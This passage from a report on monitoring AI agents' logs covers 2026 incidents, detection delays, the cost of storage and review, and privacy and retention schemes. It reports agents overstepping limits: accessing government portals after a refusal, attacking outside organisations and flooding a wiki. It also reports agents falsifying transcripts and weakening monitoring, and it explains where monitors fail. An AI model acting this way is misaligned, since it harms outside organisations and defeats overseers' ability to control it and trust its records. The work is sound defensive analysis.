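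Many runs used the same repository login, so OpenAI could not tell from the login alone which run had sent a request. If OpenAI had issued separate logins, a simple count could have shown that hundreds of supposedly isolated runs were exchanging data through one server. OpenAI has since restricted outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations, which should also make unusual traffic easier to spot.

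### Incidents that came to light much later

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. The case prompted Arora's advice to treat a new attempt after a refusal as a red flag.

A rule of that kind needs only a log of requests and responses. An operator could reduce false alarms by limiting it to outside sites unrelated to the task, or to government sites, where even a few attempts justify human review. Random sampling would have been much less useful here than in the Hugging Face case, because a 5 percent sample misses any single run 95 percent of the time.

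There were other cases like the Medicare one. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026) describes unexpected contact between OpenAI's agents and several American government sites. OpenAI's chief executive said the company was still extensively reviewing how its agents had used the internet during training and testing.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. The same commands would have been harmless in a simulation, so a monitor set up for simulated targets had no basis for flagging them. Showing the monitor more of the agent's reasoning might not have helped if the agent also took its target for part of the test. The monitor lacked information about whether the test environment could reach the internet, which a program can check before a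 test begins and record in the log.

Outsiders can sometimes detect problems that an operator has missed or not disclosed. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, so a daily count of edits would have revealed the problem at once, but nobody seems to have been monitoring the site.

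OpenAI acknowledged the episode the day after the researchers published their report in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites Reuters reporting that the company's leadership had known about it for weeks. The date an incident becomes public can therefore be a poor guide to when the operator detected it.

### A campaign directed by people

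In all these cases the agents exceeded what their operator had authorised. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a different kind of case, in which a group that it linked to the Chinese state had misused Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent about ten days establishing its extent.

The attackers had split their work into tasks that each looked harmless and had claimed to be testing the defences of legitimate clients. A provider that stores every request in full could still miss this kind of attack, known as a decomposition attack, if its monitor judges each request separately.

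The claim about defensive testing is harder to check. Snowflake could discount alerts about its own security testers because it knew what their jobs were. A provider usually has only the customer's word, which more detail about the agent's actions cannot verify. The provider would need evidence from outside the log, such as confirmation from the organisation under attack.

### Keeping logs out of an agent's reach

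Investigations like these depend on records that the agents have not altered. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors and automatic graders read. The two reports may be about different records, since a falsified transcript could mislead a reader even if OpenAI's own copy of the log remained intact.

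OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents had weakened parts of its monitoring during routine coding work, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Operators should keep logs where the agent cannot change them.

Separate copies were useful in several of these incidents. The researchers who investigated DSEwiki rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from records of its own systems. OpenAI preserved the contents of its repository on 5 July, before the rebuild that cleared the message board.

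### How long detection took

The table lists the delays, starting with the shortest. It includes the January incident that Anthropic found in August by searching old records.

| Case | Start | First noticed | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute's tests | July 2026 | July 2026 | Contained within an hour | Unusual outgoing traffic |
| Hugging Face attack, on Hugging Face's side | 11 July 2026 | By 13 July | At most about two days | Activity on its own systems |
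| Hugging Face attack, on OpenAI's side | 11 July 2026 | Alert on 19 July, link on 20 July | Eight to nine days | Unusual account use in a separate attack |
| OpenAI's first message board | 12 May 2026 | Late May | About two weeks | An internal team's observation |
| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | August | Six to eleven weeks; government told after twelve | Found by OpenAI after the event |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | Up to four months until disclosure | Disclosed by Anthropic |
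| Anthropic's January incident | January 2026 | August | Six to eight months | Search of old records |
| Misuse campaign | No confirmed date | Mid-September 2025 | Unknown | Suspicious activity |
| DSEwiki | No confirmed date | Publicly reported on 4 September 2026 | Unknown | Outside researchers |

The delays in the table are measured to different events. For the message board, the delay runs until somebody saw it, but OpenAI did not shut down the tests behind the Hugging Face attack until ten weeks after the first message. In the AI Security Institute's case, the hour is the time until containment. For Anthropic's misconfigured tests, only the disclosure date is certain, so the company may have discovered the problem considerably earlier.

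Live signals at a boundary, such as a network connection or an intruder on a server, led to the fastest detection. Searches of old records found incidents that live monitoring had missed, but they took months, which was too late to limit the damage. More detailed logs would have helped to trace requests through OpenAI's repository, and a record of the network settings might have exposed Anthropic's misconfigured tests. In most other cases, enough information seems to have existed, but the operator lacked a monitor to read it, a rule to flag it as significant, or someone with the authority to stop the run.

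### Which incidents become known

Nobody can work out from these cases how often agents cause harm or what share of harmful runs monitors detect, because the table includes only incidents that were noticed and then made public.

The first condition favours conspicuous incidents, such as a server failure, thousands of posts on a dormant website or a break-in at a well-known company. When an agent quietly deletes the only copy of a folder, as in the disk-space run, nobody notices until someone needs the files.

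The public record of incidents depends on what each company discloses. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's recent system cards (the documents it publishes with new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. This difference could reflect how much each company publishes rather than how its agents behave. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

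California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, gives some idea of how many known incidents may remain private. NPR reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, adds that the complaint alleges OpenAI had made only 27 of these cases public. If both figures are right, about two-thirds were unknown to the public. No court has tested these allegations, and the total depends on what counts as losing control. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

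The delays in the table probably understate how long detection usually takes, because the table excludes incidents that nobody has found. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents in January, and operators find 20 within a week, 20 more within six months and the other 60 never. A report written in February would list 20 incidents, all found within a week. A report written in August would list 40, half of them with delays of up to six months, and would still omit the 60 that nobody found.

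## What detailed records cost to store and review

An operator can search old records for missed incidents only if it kept them and can afford to read them. The operator has to pay to store the logs and run the monitor. If the monitor checks actions before agents take them, agents and users have to wait for the result, and if it flags a run, somebody has to review the flag. The amounts of storage, monitoring, waiting and review depend on different things, so an operator that keeps poor logs to save money may be cutting its smallest expense.

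### A formula for each cost

Let *N* be the number of runs a month. Once an operator has been keeping logs for the full retention period of *m* months, its archive holds *m* × *N* runs. If each run takes up *s* gigabytes and storage costs *p* dollars per gigabyte per month, then:

storage = *N* × *m* × *s* × *p*

A model judge costs money for each token it reads. If it reads *t* tokens per run at a price of *c* per token:

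computing = *N* × *t* × *c*

Delay arises only when the agent has to wait. Suppose the monitor checks *a* actions per run before they happen, each check takes *d* hours, a person is waiting during a share *g* of that time, and an hour of that person's time is worth *w* dollars:

delay = *N* × *a* × *d* × *g* × *w*

Finally, if a share *q* of runs reaches human reviewers, who need *h* hours for each and also cost *w* dollars an hour:

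human review = *N* × *q* × *h* × *w*

A monitor can avoid the delay by reading while the agent keeps working. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that works this way and can stop a conversation when it identifies a potential problem. The agent may have completed the harmful action by then, and OpenAI advises developers to keep human approval for consequential actions. Human approval can take far longer than a model's check. If one run in ten waits five minutes for approval, 100,000 runs wait a total of about 833 hours.

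### A firm with 100,000 runs a month

Suppose a firm's agents complete 100,000 runs a month, each with 50 tool calls. The firm can log these runs at three levels of detail. The first records only the tools' names and basic facts such as duration. The second adds arguments and results. The third is a complete record, which also includes all messages, the available reasoning and system events. The first table gives the assumptions that differ between these levels.

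| Assumption | Tool names | Arguments and results | Complete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data stored per run | 20 KB | 400 KB | 1 MB |
| Tokens the monitor reads per run | 5,000 | 120,000 | 300,000 |
| Delay per action checked in advance | 0.01 seconds | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Human time per flagged run | 90 minutes | 60 minutes | 45 minutes |

The remaining assumptions are the same for all three. The firm keeps logs for 12 months at $0.02 per gigabyte per month, and the judge costs $1 per million tokens. Both prices are round figures for illustration. A token takes up about four bytes. The judge reads every run once after it ends. Ten actions per run also need a check before they happen. If the log has only tool names, a simple rule does this check. Otherwise the judge does it, reading only the current step. A person is waiting during a tenth of the delay. Reviewers examine 0.2 percent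 of runs, or 200 a month, and an hour of anyone's time costs $80.

| Monthly cost | Tool names | Arguments and results | Complete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | $0.50 | $10 | $24 |
| Computing | $500 | $12,000 | $30,000 |
| Delay | $20 | $2,200 | $4,400 |
| Human review | $24,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 |
| Total | about $25,000 | about $30,000 | about $46,000 |

Storage costs are negligible at every level. Even a searchable log service that charged $0.50 per gigabyte ingested would add only $50 a month to the cost of the complete record. Computing is the largest cost of the complete record, and it depends heavily on the judge's price. At a tenth of the assumed price, the complete record would cost about $19,000 a month in total, less than the log of tool names.

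That last comparison depends on the least certain assumption, that reviewers work faster with better logs. If every review took 45 minutes, logging only tool names would cost about $12,500 a month and be the cheapest option at either price. It would still be poor value, because reviewers can learn so little from tool names alone.

The example leaves out the cost of the engineers who build and maintain the system. It also assumes 200 flags at every level, although a monitor with a better log should raise fewer false alarms or catch more harm. At the precision Snowflake found in its review, about 7 of the 200 flagged runs would be real cases. The firm would then pay about $6,800 for each case it confirmed using the complete record.

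### Paying for the same text many times

The way an operator records a run can matter more than how much it records. An agent's control loop sends the whole text so far to the model at every step. If the operator saves each of these requests in full, the first step's text appears in the log 50 times in a run of 50 steps, the second step's 49 times, and so on. With *n* steps that each add *k* bytes, the log contains

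*k* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *k* × *n*(*n* + 1) / 2

bytes, whereas a log that stores each step once contains *k* × *n*. The ratio is (*n* + 1)/2, or 25.5 for 50 steps.

For the firm in the example, the complete record would grow from 1 to 25.5 megabytes per run. Storage would rise to about $610 a month, which is still affordable. But reviewing each run afterwards would cost over $600,000 a month if the judge read every copy, compared with $25,000 if it read each step once. The cost of a real-time monitor grows in the same way if it rereads the entire history before every action, though many model providers charge less for text their system has just processed.

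### OpenAI's 50-petabyte review

Around the start of September 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began the largest known review of agent logs, searching the records of its agents' training and test runs for other unauthorised activity. It publishes the results on a page called *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

An update to that page on 30 September gave the size of the task. According to Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the archive holds about 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes, and OpenAI is working back through it month by month. The computing uses about 7,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 processors and costs over half a million dollars a day, which works out at roughly $3 per processor per hour.

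The search covers cases in which agents changed websites, bypassed access controls, or used passwords or other credentials. After a broad initial search, AI models narrow down the results in three rounds of review, and people investigate the remaining cases. Antipov (2026) reports in *50 петабайт улик* that each case takes a person between 45 minutes and several days, because they have to compare the logs with the model's actions and the context of its access.

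By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of what Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), called incidents of unauthorised activity. The incidents vary in seriousness. OpenAI sends a notice when a model has bypassed security controls without authorisation or affected a service's availability, including in doubtful cases. Zahn reports that a notice does not mean an agent reached private information or compromised a system. One of OpenAI's five categories is "agent spam", in which agents post on other people's websites.

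After a month, OpenAI had found nothing as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, though it expected more cases. One came to light just before the update. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI discovered on 29 September that its agents had accessed non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government website in June. OpenAI informed the state after a 48-hour review. The Guardian attributed the gap between this disclosure and the earlier one about Medicare to the volume of data.

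As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published newer figures for the review's progress or cost. It said in the autumn that it planned to add computing power, but even if spending stayed at half a million dollars a day from September to the end of November, the total would be about $45 million. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside evaluators access to its systems. One of them, METR, will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. That should provide an independent check on current monitoring, but it is separate from the search of old records.

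### Where the money in that review goes

Storage is a small part of the total cost, even for an archive of 50 petabytes. At the price assumed above, it would cost about $1 million a month, compared with about $15 million a month for the computing used in the review.

OpenAI cannot be paying a model to read the whole archive. If it were all text, it would contain about 12.5 quadrillion tokens, and a judge at $1 per million tokens would cost $12.5 billion. OpenAI runs its own models and presumably pays much less than a customer would, but even at a tenth of that price, reading the archive would take almost seven years at half a million dollars a day. The broad search at the start must therefore discard most of the data before any capable model reads it, unless much of the archive is duplicates or material that is not text. Anything the search wrongly discards will not reach the later rounds,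 and OpenAI has published no estimate of how much that is.

The cost of human review is harder to estimate, because OpenAI has not said how many cases its staff examined. If they had investigated only 100, one for each organisation, the work would have taken 75 hours at 45 minutes each, or 2,400 hours at three working days each. At $80 an hour, even 2,400 hours of review would cost less than half a day of computing. If only one case in 30 led to a notice, about the precision that Snowflake measured, the staff would have spent between 2,250 and 72,000 hours. The higher figure equals 450 people working full time for a month, and it might be harder to find that many qualified investigators than to pay them.

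A deep investigation is expensive even when the number of runs is small. METR (2026) estimates that its investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, so the average was about $300 per transcript, more than a thousand times the 25 cents that one reading of a complete record costs in the example. The computing was also used for experiments, and the runs were exceptionally long, so this average doesn't show what it costs to read an ordinary run.

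### Would better-structured logs have made it cheaper?

Part of the work probably could have taken far fewer resources. If OpenAI's systems had written one short entry for every request to an outside website, with the run number, the address, the request type, the credential and the site's response, a program could have listed every run that changed something on a website, or that was refused and later got through. Both are among the things OpenAI is looking for. If such an index took up a thousandth of the archive, it would be 50 terabytes, small enough for an ordinary database system.

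The index would also help the investigators, who now have to work out which agent and which action produced a given entry. Shared logins made this difficult in OpenAI's software repository. Adding a run number to each request when it is made takes almost no effort, but reconstructing it months later may take a person hours.

However, an index helps only with questions that somebody anticipated. OpenAI could easily have set up a count of requests to government websites in June 2026, but it may have seen no reason to before it learned of the Medicare case. If an agent used a password inside a script, the index might contain only the script's name. And no log format can show whether a government agency meant a file to be public, a question OpenAI's investigators face repeatedly.

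Structured logs would therefore have reduced the cost of finding candidates more than the cost of judging them. The saving could have been large, since most of the known expense is computing, but its size is a guess because OpenAI has not described how its archive is organised.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI, a draft standard for software records, offer a common format for such entries. They describe a run as a set of spans, each of which records one operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, with its start and end times and a list of labelled facts. Spans from the same run share a number, so a reader can put them back together even when different computers produced them.

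By default, software that follows the conventions should not record the standing instructions, the user's messages or the model's output. Tool arguments and results are also optional. The default log still includes the name of the model or tool, the duration, any error and the number of tokens. An operator who keeps these defaults therefore has a log like the one in the left-hand column of the cost tables.

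The conventions let the operator either attach the content to the spans, which suits test systems with little traffic, or put it in a separate store and record only a reference in the span. Separate storage suits large systems because engineers can search the small spans quickly, while the content has its own access rules and deletion date. However, a monitor with access only to the spans then lacks the content, even though the operator kept it.

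The default makes sense for a standard that thousands of companies might adopt without reading closely, but an operator that wants to detect more than malfunctions has to change the default before anything goes wrong.

### Ways to spend less

An operator that records only a sample of runs can decide whether to record each one when it starts (head sampling) or after it ends (tail sampling). Head sampling is cheaper because the software doesn't handle the runs it skips. Tail sampling requires temporary storage for every run, but it lets the operator keep all runs with errors, high costs or a monitor's flag, plus a random share of the rest. The disk-space run had no errors and cost little, so tail sampling would keep it only if it happened to be in the random share.

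Either way, a small sample will usually miss rare harm. The example suggests that a better compromise for most firms is to keep every log and have the judge read only a sample. Reading 5 percent of complete records after the run would cut the computing cost of that review from $25,000 to $1,250 a month. Keeping the other 95 percent costs about $23, and the firm can still search them if a customer complains.

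Short summaries save reviewers time. If a separate model writes them, they save less computing than they might seem to, because the model has to read the complete run first. An agent can summarise its own run with little extra computing, but it may leave out what a reviewer needs. Summaries are more useful as a guide to the full record than as a replacement for it. A reviewer who read "Removed old files and freed 62 GB" would know where to look, if the command and the folder's name were still available.

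Many operators would like to record full detail only after a trigger, such as an attempt to delete something or a refused request. This would lose everything that came before the trigger. In the disk-space run, a record triggered by the deletion would include the command but not the standing instruction, given at the start, to ask before deleting backups. An operator can solve this by holding the full record of every run for a few hours and saving it permanently only if a trigger fires. But the record is still lost if the harm doesn't set off a trigger within those hours. OpenAI discovered the Medicare case about two months after it happened, long after a temporary record would have expired.

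Cheap monitors that pass cases to costly ones offer the largest saving on computing. If the first monitor costs *c*₁ per run and passes on a share *q*₁, and the second costs *c*₂ and passes on a share *q*₂ of what it receives, then:

cost per run = *c*₁ + *q*₁*c*₂ + *q*₁*q*₂*c*₃ + …

Suppose the firm screens all its runs with a probe that costs one ten-thousandth as much as the judge, a ratio that the Google DeepMind tests suggest is achievable. The probe passes 2 percent of runs to the judge, which reads them for 25 cents each. The judge passes a tenth of those to an investigative agent, which costs $5 per run. The total is about 1.5 cents per run, or $1,500 a month, compared with $25,000 if the judge read every run.

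Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a system of this kind. Activation probes look for suspicious patterns, other models review the reasoning and tool use, investigative agents read the full transcript, and people handle what remains. In September 2026 a model reached the live internet during training. The system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still under way. Catching a case this early takes much less work than reconstructing it from an archive months later.

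As in any chain of monitors, the later ones cannot catch harm that the first one missed. A probe also needs access to a model's activations, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually do not have. They can run a small open model over the text instead, but this costs more.

Shorter retention saves the least money. Keeping complete records for one month instead of twelve would save the firm $22 a month, but it could then no longer investigate harm that took longer to discover. With a 30-day limit, OpenAI could not have found the June access to Medicare in August, and with a 90-day limit, Anthropic could not have found its January incident. Cost is therefore a weak reason to delete logs early, except at the scale of OpenAI's archive, while privacy and promises to customers are stronger reasons.

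### What practitioners report

The best collection of practitioners' views on monitoring is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the American standards agency NIST as NIST AI 800-4. It draws on three workshops held in April and May 2025 and on 87 papers. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They included developers, companies that deploy AI systems, compute providers and independent evaluators.

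The barriers include the money, computing power and staff that monitoring requires, and the difficulty of hiring and training people who can do it. A related worry was that human review cannot keep up when a company quickly adds users. Some participants asked how human labelling should work with model judges, which suggests that even experienced teams had not settled how to divide the work.

Fragmented records came up repeatedly. Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as a challenge and note that developers, hosting companies and deployers each have only part of the information. Some employees also use AI services through personal accounts, so their employer has no logs of that use. The firm in the example might therefore know of 100,000 runs when its staff had started many more.

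One participant complained that a company cannot build a single monitoring platform for all its use cases because metrics are computed differently for each one. Others did not know which commercial tools anyone had tested, or what to do once a monitor finds something unusual. A shared log format would partly solve the first problem, but it would not help people decide how to respond to unusual findings. Something similar happened at OpenAI in June and July 2026, when staff saw alerts and let the test continue.

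Participants also raised the variability of AI systems. One called the measurement of uncertainty in monitoring "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored." Measuring it raises the cost of review, because an operator has to run a monitor several times on the same logs to learn how far to trust its verdicts, and each run costs as much as the first.

All of this is opinion rather than measurement. Rao and colleagues worked from near-verbatim notes of anonymous remarks, which two reviewers sorted into themes. The number of remarks on a theme doesn't measure how much money or harm is involved. Participants discussed how people interact with AI systems more than the papers did, and security less, which may reflect who came to the workshops. The workshops took place more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face, and the same people might rank the problems differently now.

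## Privacy, retention and the law on agent logs

The main reason for firms to delete their agents' logs is to protect the people whose information the logs contain, many of whom have never used an agent. Storage cost is a weaker reason, because most firms could afford to keep the logs for years.

### What an agent's log reveals

A chat log mostly contains what a user chose to type and what the model replied, but a log of an agent's tool results includes whatever the agent opened. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes *dots*, always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects. Such an agent might search a manager's mailbox for a meeting date and find a message from an employee who can't come in on Tuesdays because he is having chemotherapy. The agent needs only the day of the week, but the whole message goes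 into the log. The employee never used the agent and probably doesn't know that the log exists.

The hiring agent's log would contain every applicant's CV and interview. Other logs contain passwords, because an agent that reads a configuration file copies the file's contents into the log. Anyone who steals the log can use those passwords until somebody changes them.

A more careful agent can produce a more sensitive log. In the disk-space run, the agent deleted "old_exports" without looking inside. If it had opened the largest file first, it might have recognised the customer database and left it alone, but the log would then have contained customers' records.

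Chan and colleagues expect this problem to grow because, if agents take over a wide variety of people's activities, information about the agents will amount to information about their users. Willing (2026) makes the same point about companies in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, arguing that an agent with access to financial applications, internal documents and software can expose far more than a chatbot that processes one customer's transcript.

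### Four kinds of limit

An operator can limit what it collects, how long it keeps the log, who may read it, and in what form. Each limit protects the employee in the example differently. If the operator never records his message, nobody can steal it from the log. If the operator deletes the log after 30 days, the message is exposed for those 30 days. If only two reviewers have access, he still depends on their discretion and on the operator's security.

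Chan and colleagues distinguish three forms of information. Aggregated information means statistics such as the share of runs that involved health data. De-identified records describe single runs without naming anyone, and identifiable records include the names. Readers may have access to all records, to the results of approved searches, or only to particular records they show a compelling need for. Chan and colleagues recommend granting only the access that a legitimate purpose requires, and suggest that an outside adjudicator could approve requests for identifiable records.

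Removing names is often not enough for agent logs. In a team of eight, everyone would know who wrote the message about chemotherapy.

### Masking parts of the log

An operator can mask sensitive details before a monitor or reviewer reads the log. OpenAI has released a model for this called Privacy Filter. It marks eight kinds of text: names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords.

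Masking passwords barely weakens monitoring, as long as the log still shows which credential the agent used. Masking other details can hide the harm. In the bracket run, the manager allowed the agent to email a confidential drawing to Alder, and the agent also sent it to Birch. If the filter replaces both addresses with the same label, the log won't show that one recipient lacked approval. Masking dates would have hidden that "old_exports" had not changed for seven months.

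Consistent aliases, which Snowflake's detector uses, solve part of the problem. If Alder is always "recipient 1" and Birch always "recipient 2", the monitor can check the approval, but not whether recipient 2 is a supplier or a competitor unless the alias includes that fact. Aliases also let a reader connect everything one person did, which makes that person easier to identify.

### Clio and the loss of rare cases

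A provider can also study groups of conversations instead of individual ones. In December 2024 Alex Tamkin, Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described a system for this called Clio. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio represents the meaning of each summary as a list of numbers and uses these lists to group similar summaries. A model then writes a title and description for each group, and Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations. After a further check for private information, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

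Clio can reveal coordinated misuse. It found a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search engine spam, although the individual conversations did not look like violations. But Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and granularity. Smaller groups give a more precise picture of what people do but reveal more about the individuals in them.

This trade-off is severe for rare harm. Suppose a provider's agents complete 10 million runs, 100 of which destroy a backup, and the provider requires every group to contain at least 1,000 runs. The 100 harmful runs would be hidden in a much larger group with a title like "freeing disk space". Even if they formed their own group, someone would have to check the individual records to find out which backups were gone.

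Differential privacy, which Chan and colleagues suggest for summary statistics, makes the loss measurable. It adds random noise so that one person's data can hardly affect what the provider publishes. For any possible result, the requirement is:

*P*(result with the person's data) ≤ e^*ε* × *P*(result without it)

and the same must hold with the two sides exchanged. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. With *ε* = 0.5, one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 1.65. A standard way to publish a count is to add noise with an average size of *k*/*ε*, where *k* is the largest number of runs that one person can contribute. If *k* is 50, the published count is off by 100 runs on average. A firm could still learn that agents deleted files in about 30,000 of its runs, but it couldn't tell whether 20 of them had destroyed a backup or none had.

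### Zero data retention

Many business customers want their provider to store nothing. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible customers that it will not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. Automated systems still check each request, but before 2026 they could not check several requests together.

This restricts a monitor less within a single run than across several. The control loop usually resends the whole text at every step, so the latest request contains the original instruction and the earlier tool calls, although in very long runs the agent's software may have shortened the early steps. The monitor has no history of earlier runs. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product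 policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another, and either conversation could be ordinary research.

Zero retention also prevents the provider from searching customers' runs later. OpenAI found the Medicare case in old records of its own agents' training and test runs, but it could not search customers' runs that it had never stored.

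OpenAI's zero data retention has exceptions. The company keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because American law requires it to report such material. According to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*, some features, including stored conversations and files, have their own rules, and the tool provider's policy covers data that an agent sends to an outside tool. An agent with ten connected tools may therefore leave records with ten companies. Willing advises buyers to ask separately about prompts, metadata and safety signals, and about which countries' authorities can access the servers.

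### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a way to look for patterns across requests without letting its staff read them. It calls this Private Safety Processing, and it works in four steps:

1. The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
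2. An automated system examines related interactions together.
3. If it finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate with its own records and may share content with OpenAI to appeal.

OpenAI wants to keep zero data retention because many customers have security obligations, or promises to their own clients, that don't allow a provider to keep sensitive content. It also accepts that serious risks may be visible only across several interactions. Its scheme, Private Safety Processing, is for eligible business customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the scheme does not extend to ChatGPT's consumer plans, which never had zero retention.

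OpenAI began rolling out the system in September and had promised a technical white paper for the same month. In late November it started testing an addition called Private Inference with a small group of customers. Private Inference isolates a customer's data in protected hardware while the model processes it, so OpenAI cannot see the data at that stage either.

Outside assessments have so far dealt with the design rather than measured results. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details, including on how it would handle false positives. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia of the research firm Greyhound calls the design entirely feasible and says verification is the hard part. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information, and that zero retention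 moves the burden of investigating incidents to the customer.

The verification problem affects OpenAI as well, because only the customer can tell it whether an alert labelled "cyber, high severity" was correct. Customers want to keep their access, so they have good reason to report false alarms but less reason to confirm that their own staff did something wrong. OpenAI could therefore overestimate how many of its alerts are false.

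Showing analysts only categories also makes unfamiliar harm harder to discover, because they can count only the kinds of harm someone has already defined.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* initially required the company to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, including those of business customers who previously had zero retention. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and applied to Claude Mythos 5, Claude Fable 5 and later models of similar capability.

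Anthropic argued that some misuse, such as espionage by states or large-scale data extortion, becomes visible only when its classifiers can compare many requests. By default, none of its staff could read the data. If an automated system flagged a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log that they could not alter recorded each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

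The company predicted in a report that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to ..." (quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). According to Willing, Microsoft was among the companies that restricted their internal use of the models.

In September Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many customers accepted the security argument but could not let another company hold their data. Some must follow rules about who may read legal documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to review any flags.

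Customers can now keep the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, but the 30-day requirement remains. Metz reports that the cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which performs "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks. The software alerts Anthropic when it finds something, but Anthropic has no access to the related content.

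A public beta opened on 23 November. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, describes the alert as a "Safety Case" that lists the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team reads the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. That report should help Anthropic estimate how often its flags are correct, although the estimate still depends on what the customer tells it.

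The old terms remain the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to Claude Fable 5.2 from November 2026, states that Anthropic also offers some eligible customers zero retention for their internal applications for a limited time, while they move to the new system. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these customers' traffic.

In August, Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider to hold the alert. Anthropic's new option divides them the same way as OpenAI's, so the two companies are now closer.

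The table compares these arrangements by what they make harder to detect.

| Arrangement | Who holds the content | What the provider's staff can see | What becomes harder to detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of conversations, as in Clio | The provider | Descriptions of groups | Any single harmful run |
| Zero retention with checks on single requests | The customer, if it keeps a copy | The type of activity flagged | Misuse spread over several runs, and any harm that only a later search would find |
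| Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys | The category and severity of an alert | New kinds of harm, and misuse that the customer conceals |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer, for 30 days | Monitoring data without content | The same, and harm that develops over more than 30 days |
| Anthropic's default terms | Anthropic or its cloud partner, for 30 days | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers | Harm that develops over more than 30 days |

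Letting the customer hold the logs is a weaker safeguard when the customer is responsible for the harm. Suppose the company's managers had told the administrator in the disk-space run to destroy records that auditors had requested. Any alert would go to the company, which could report that the deletion was routine.

For most alerts, though, the customer is probably a better reviewer than the provider. Snowflake's reviewers could recognise most of the flagged sessions as authorised work because they knew what their colleagues were supposed to be doing. A provider's staff wouldn't know that, even with the full transcript.

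### The AI Act's duty to keep logs

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to log what certain AI systems do. The three relevant provisions apply only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk.

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, helping its provider to monitor it once it is on the market, and letting the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.
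- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to keep these logs as far as they are under its control.
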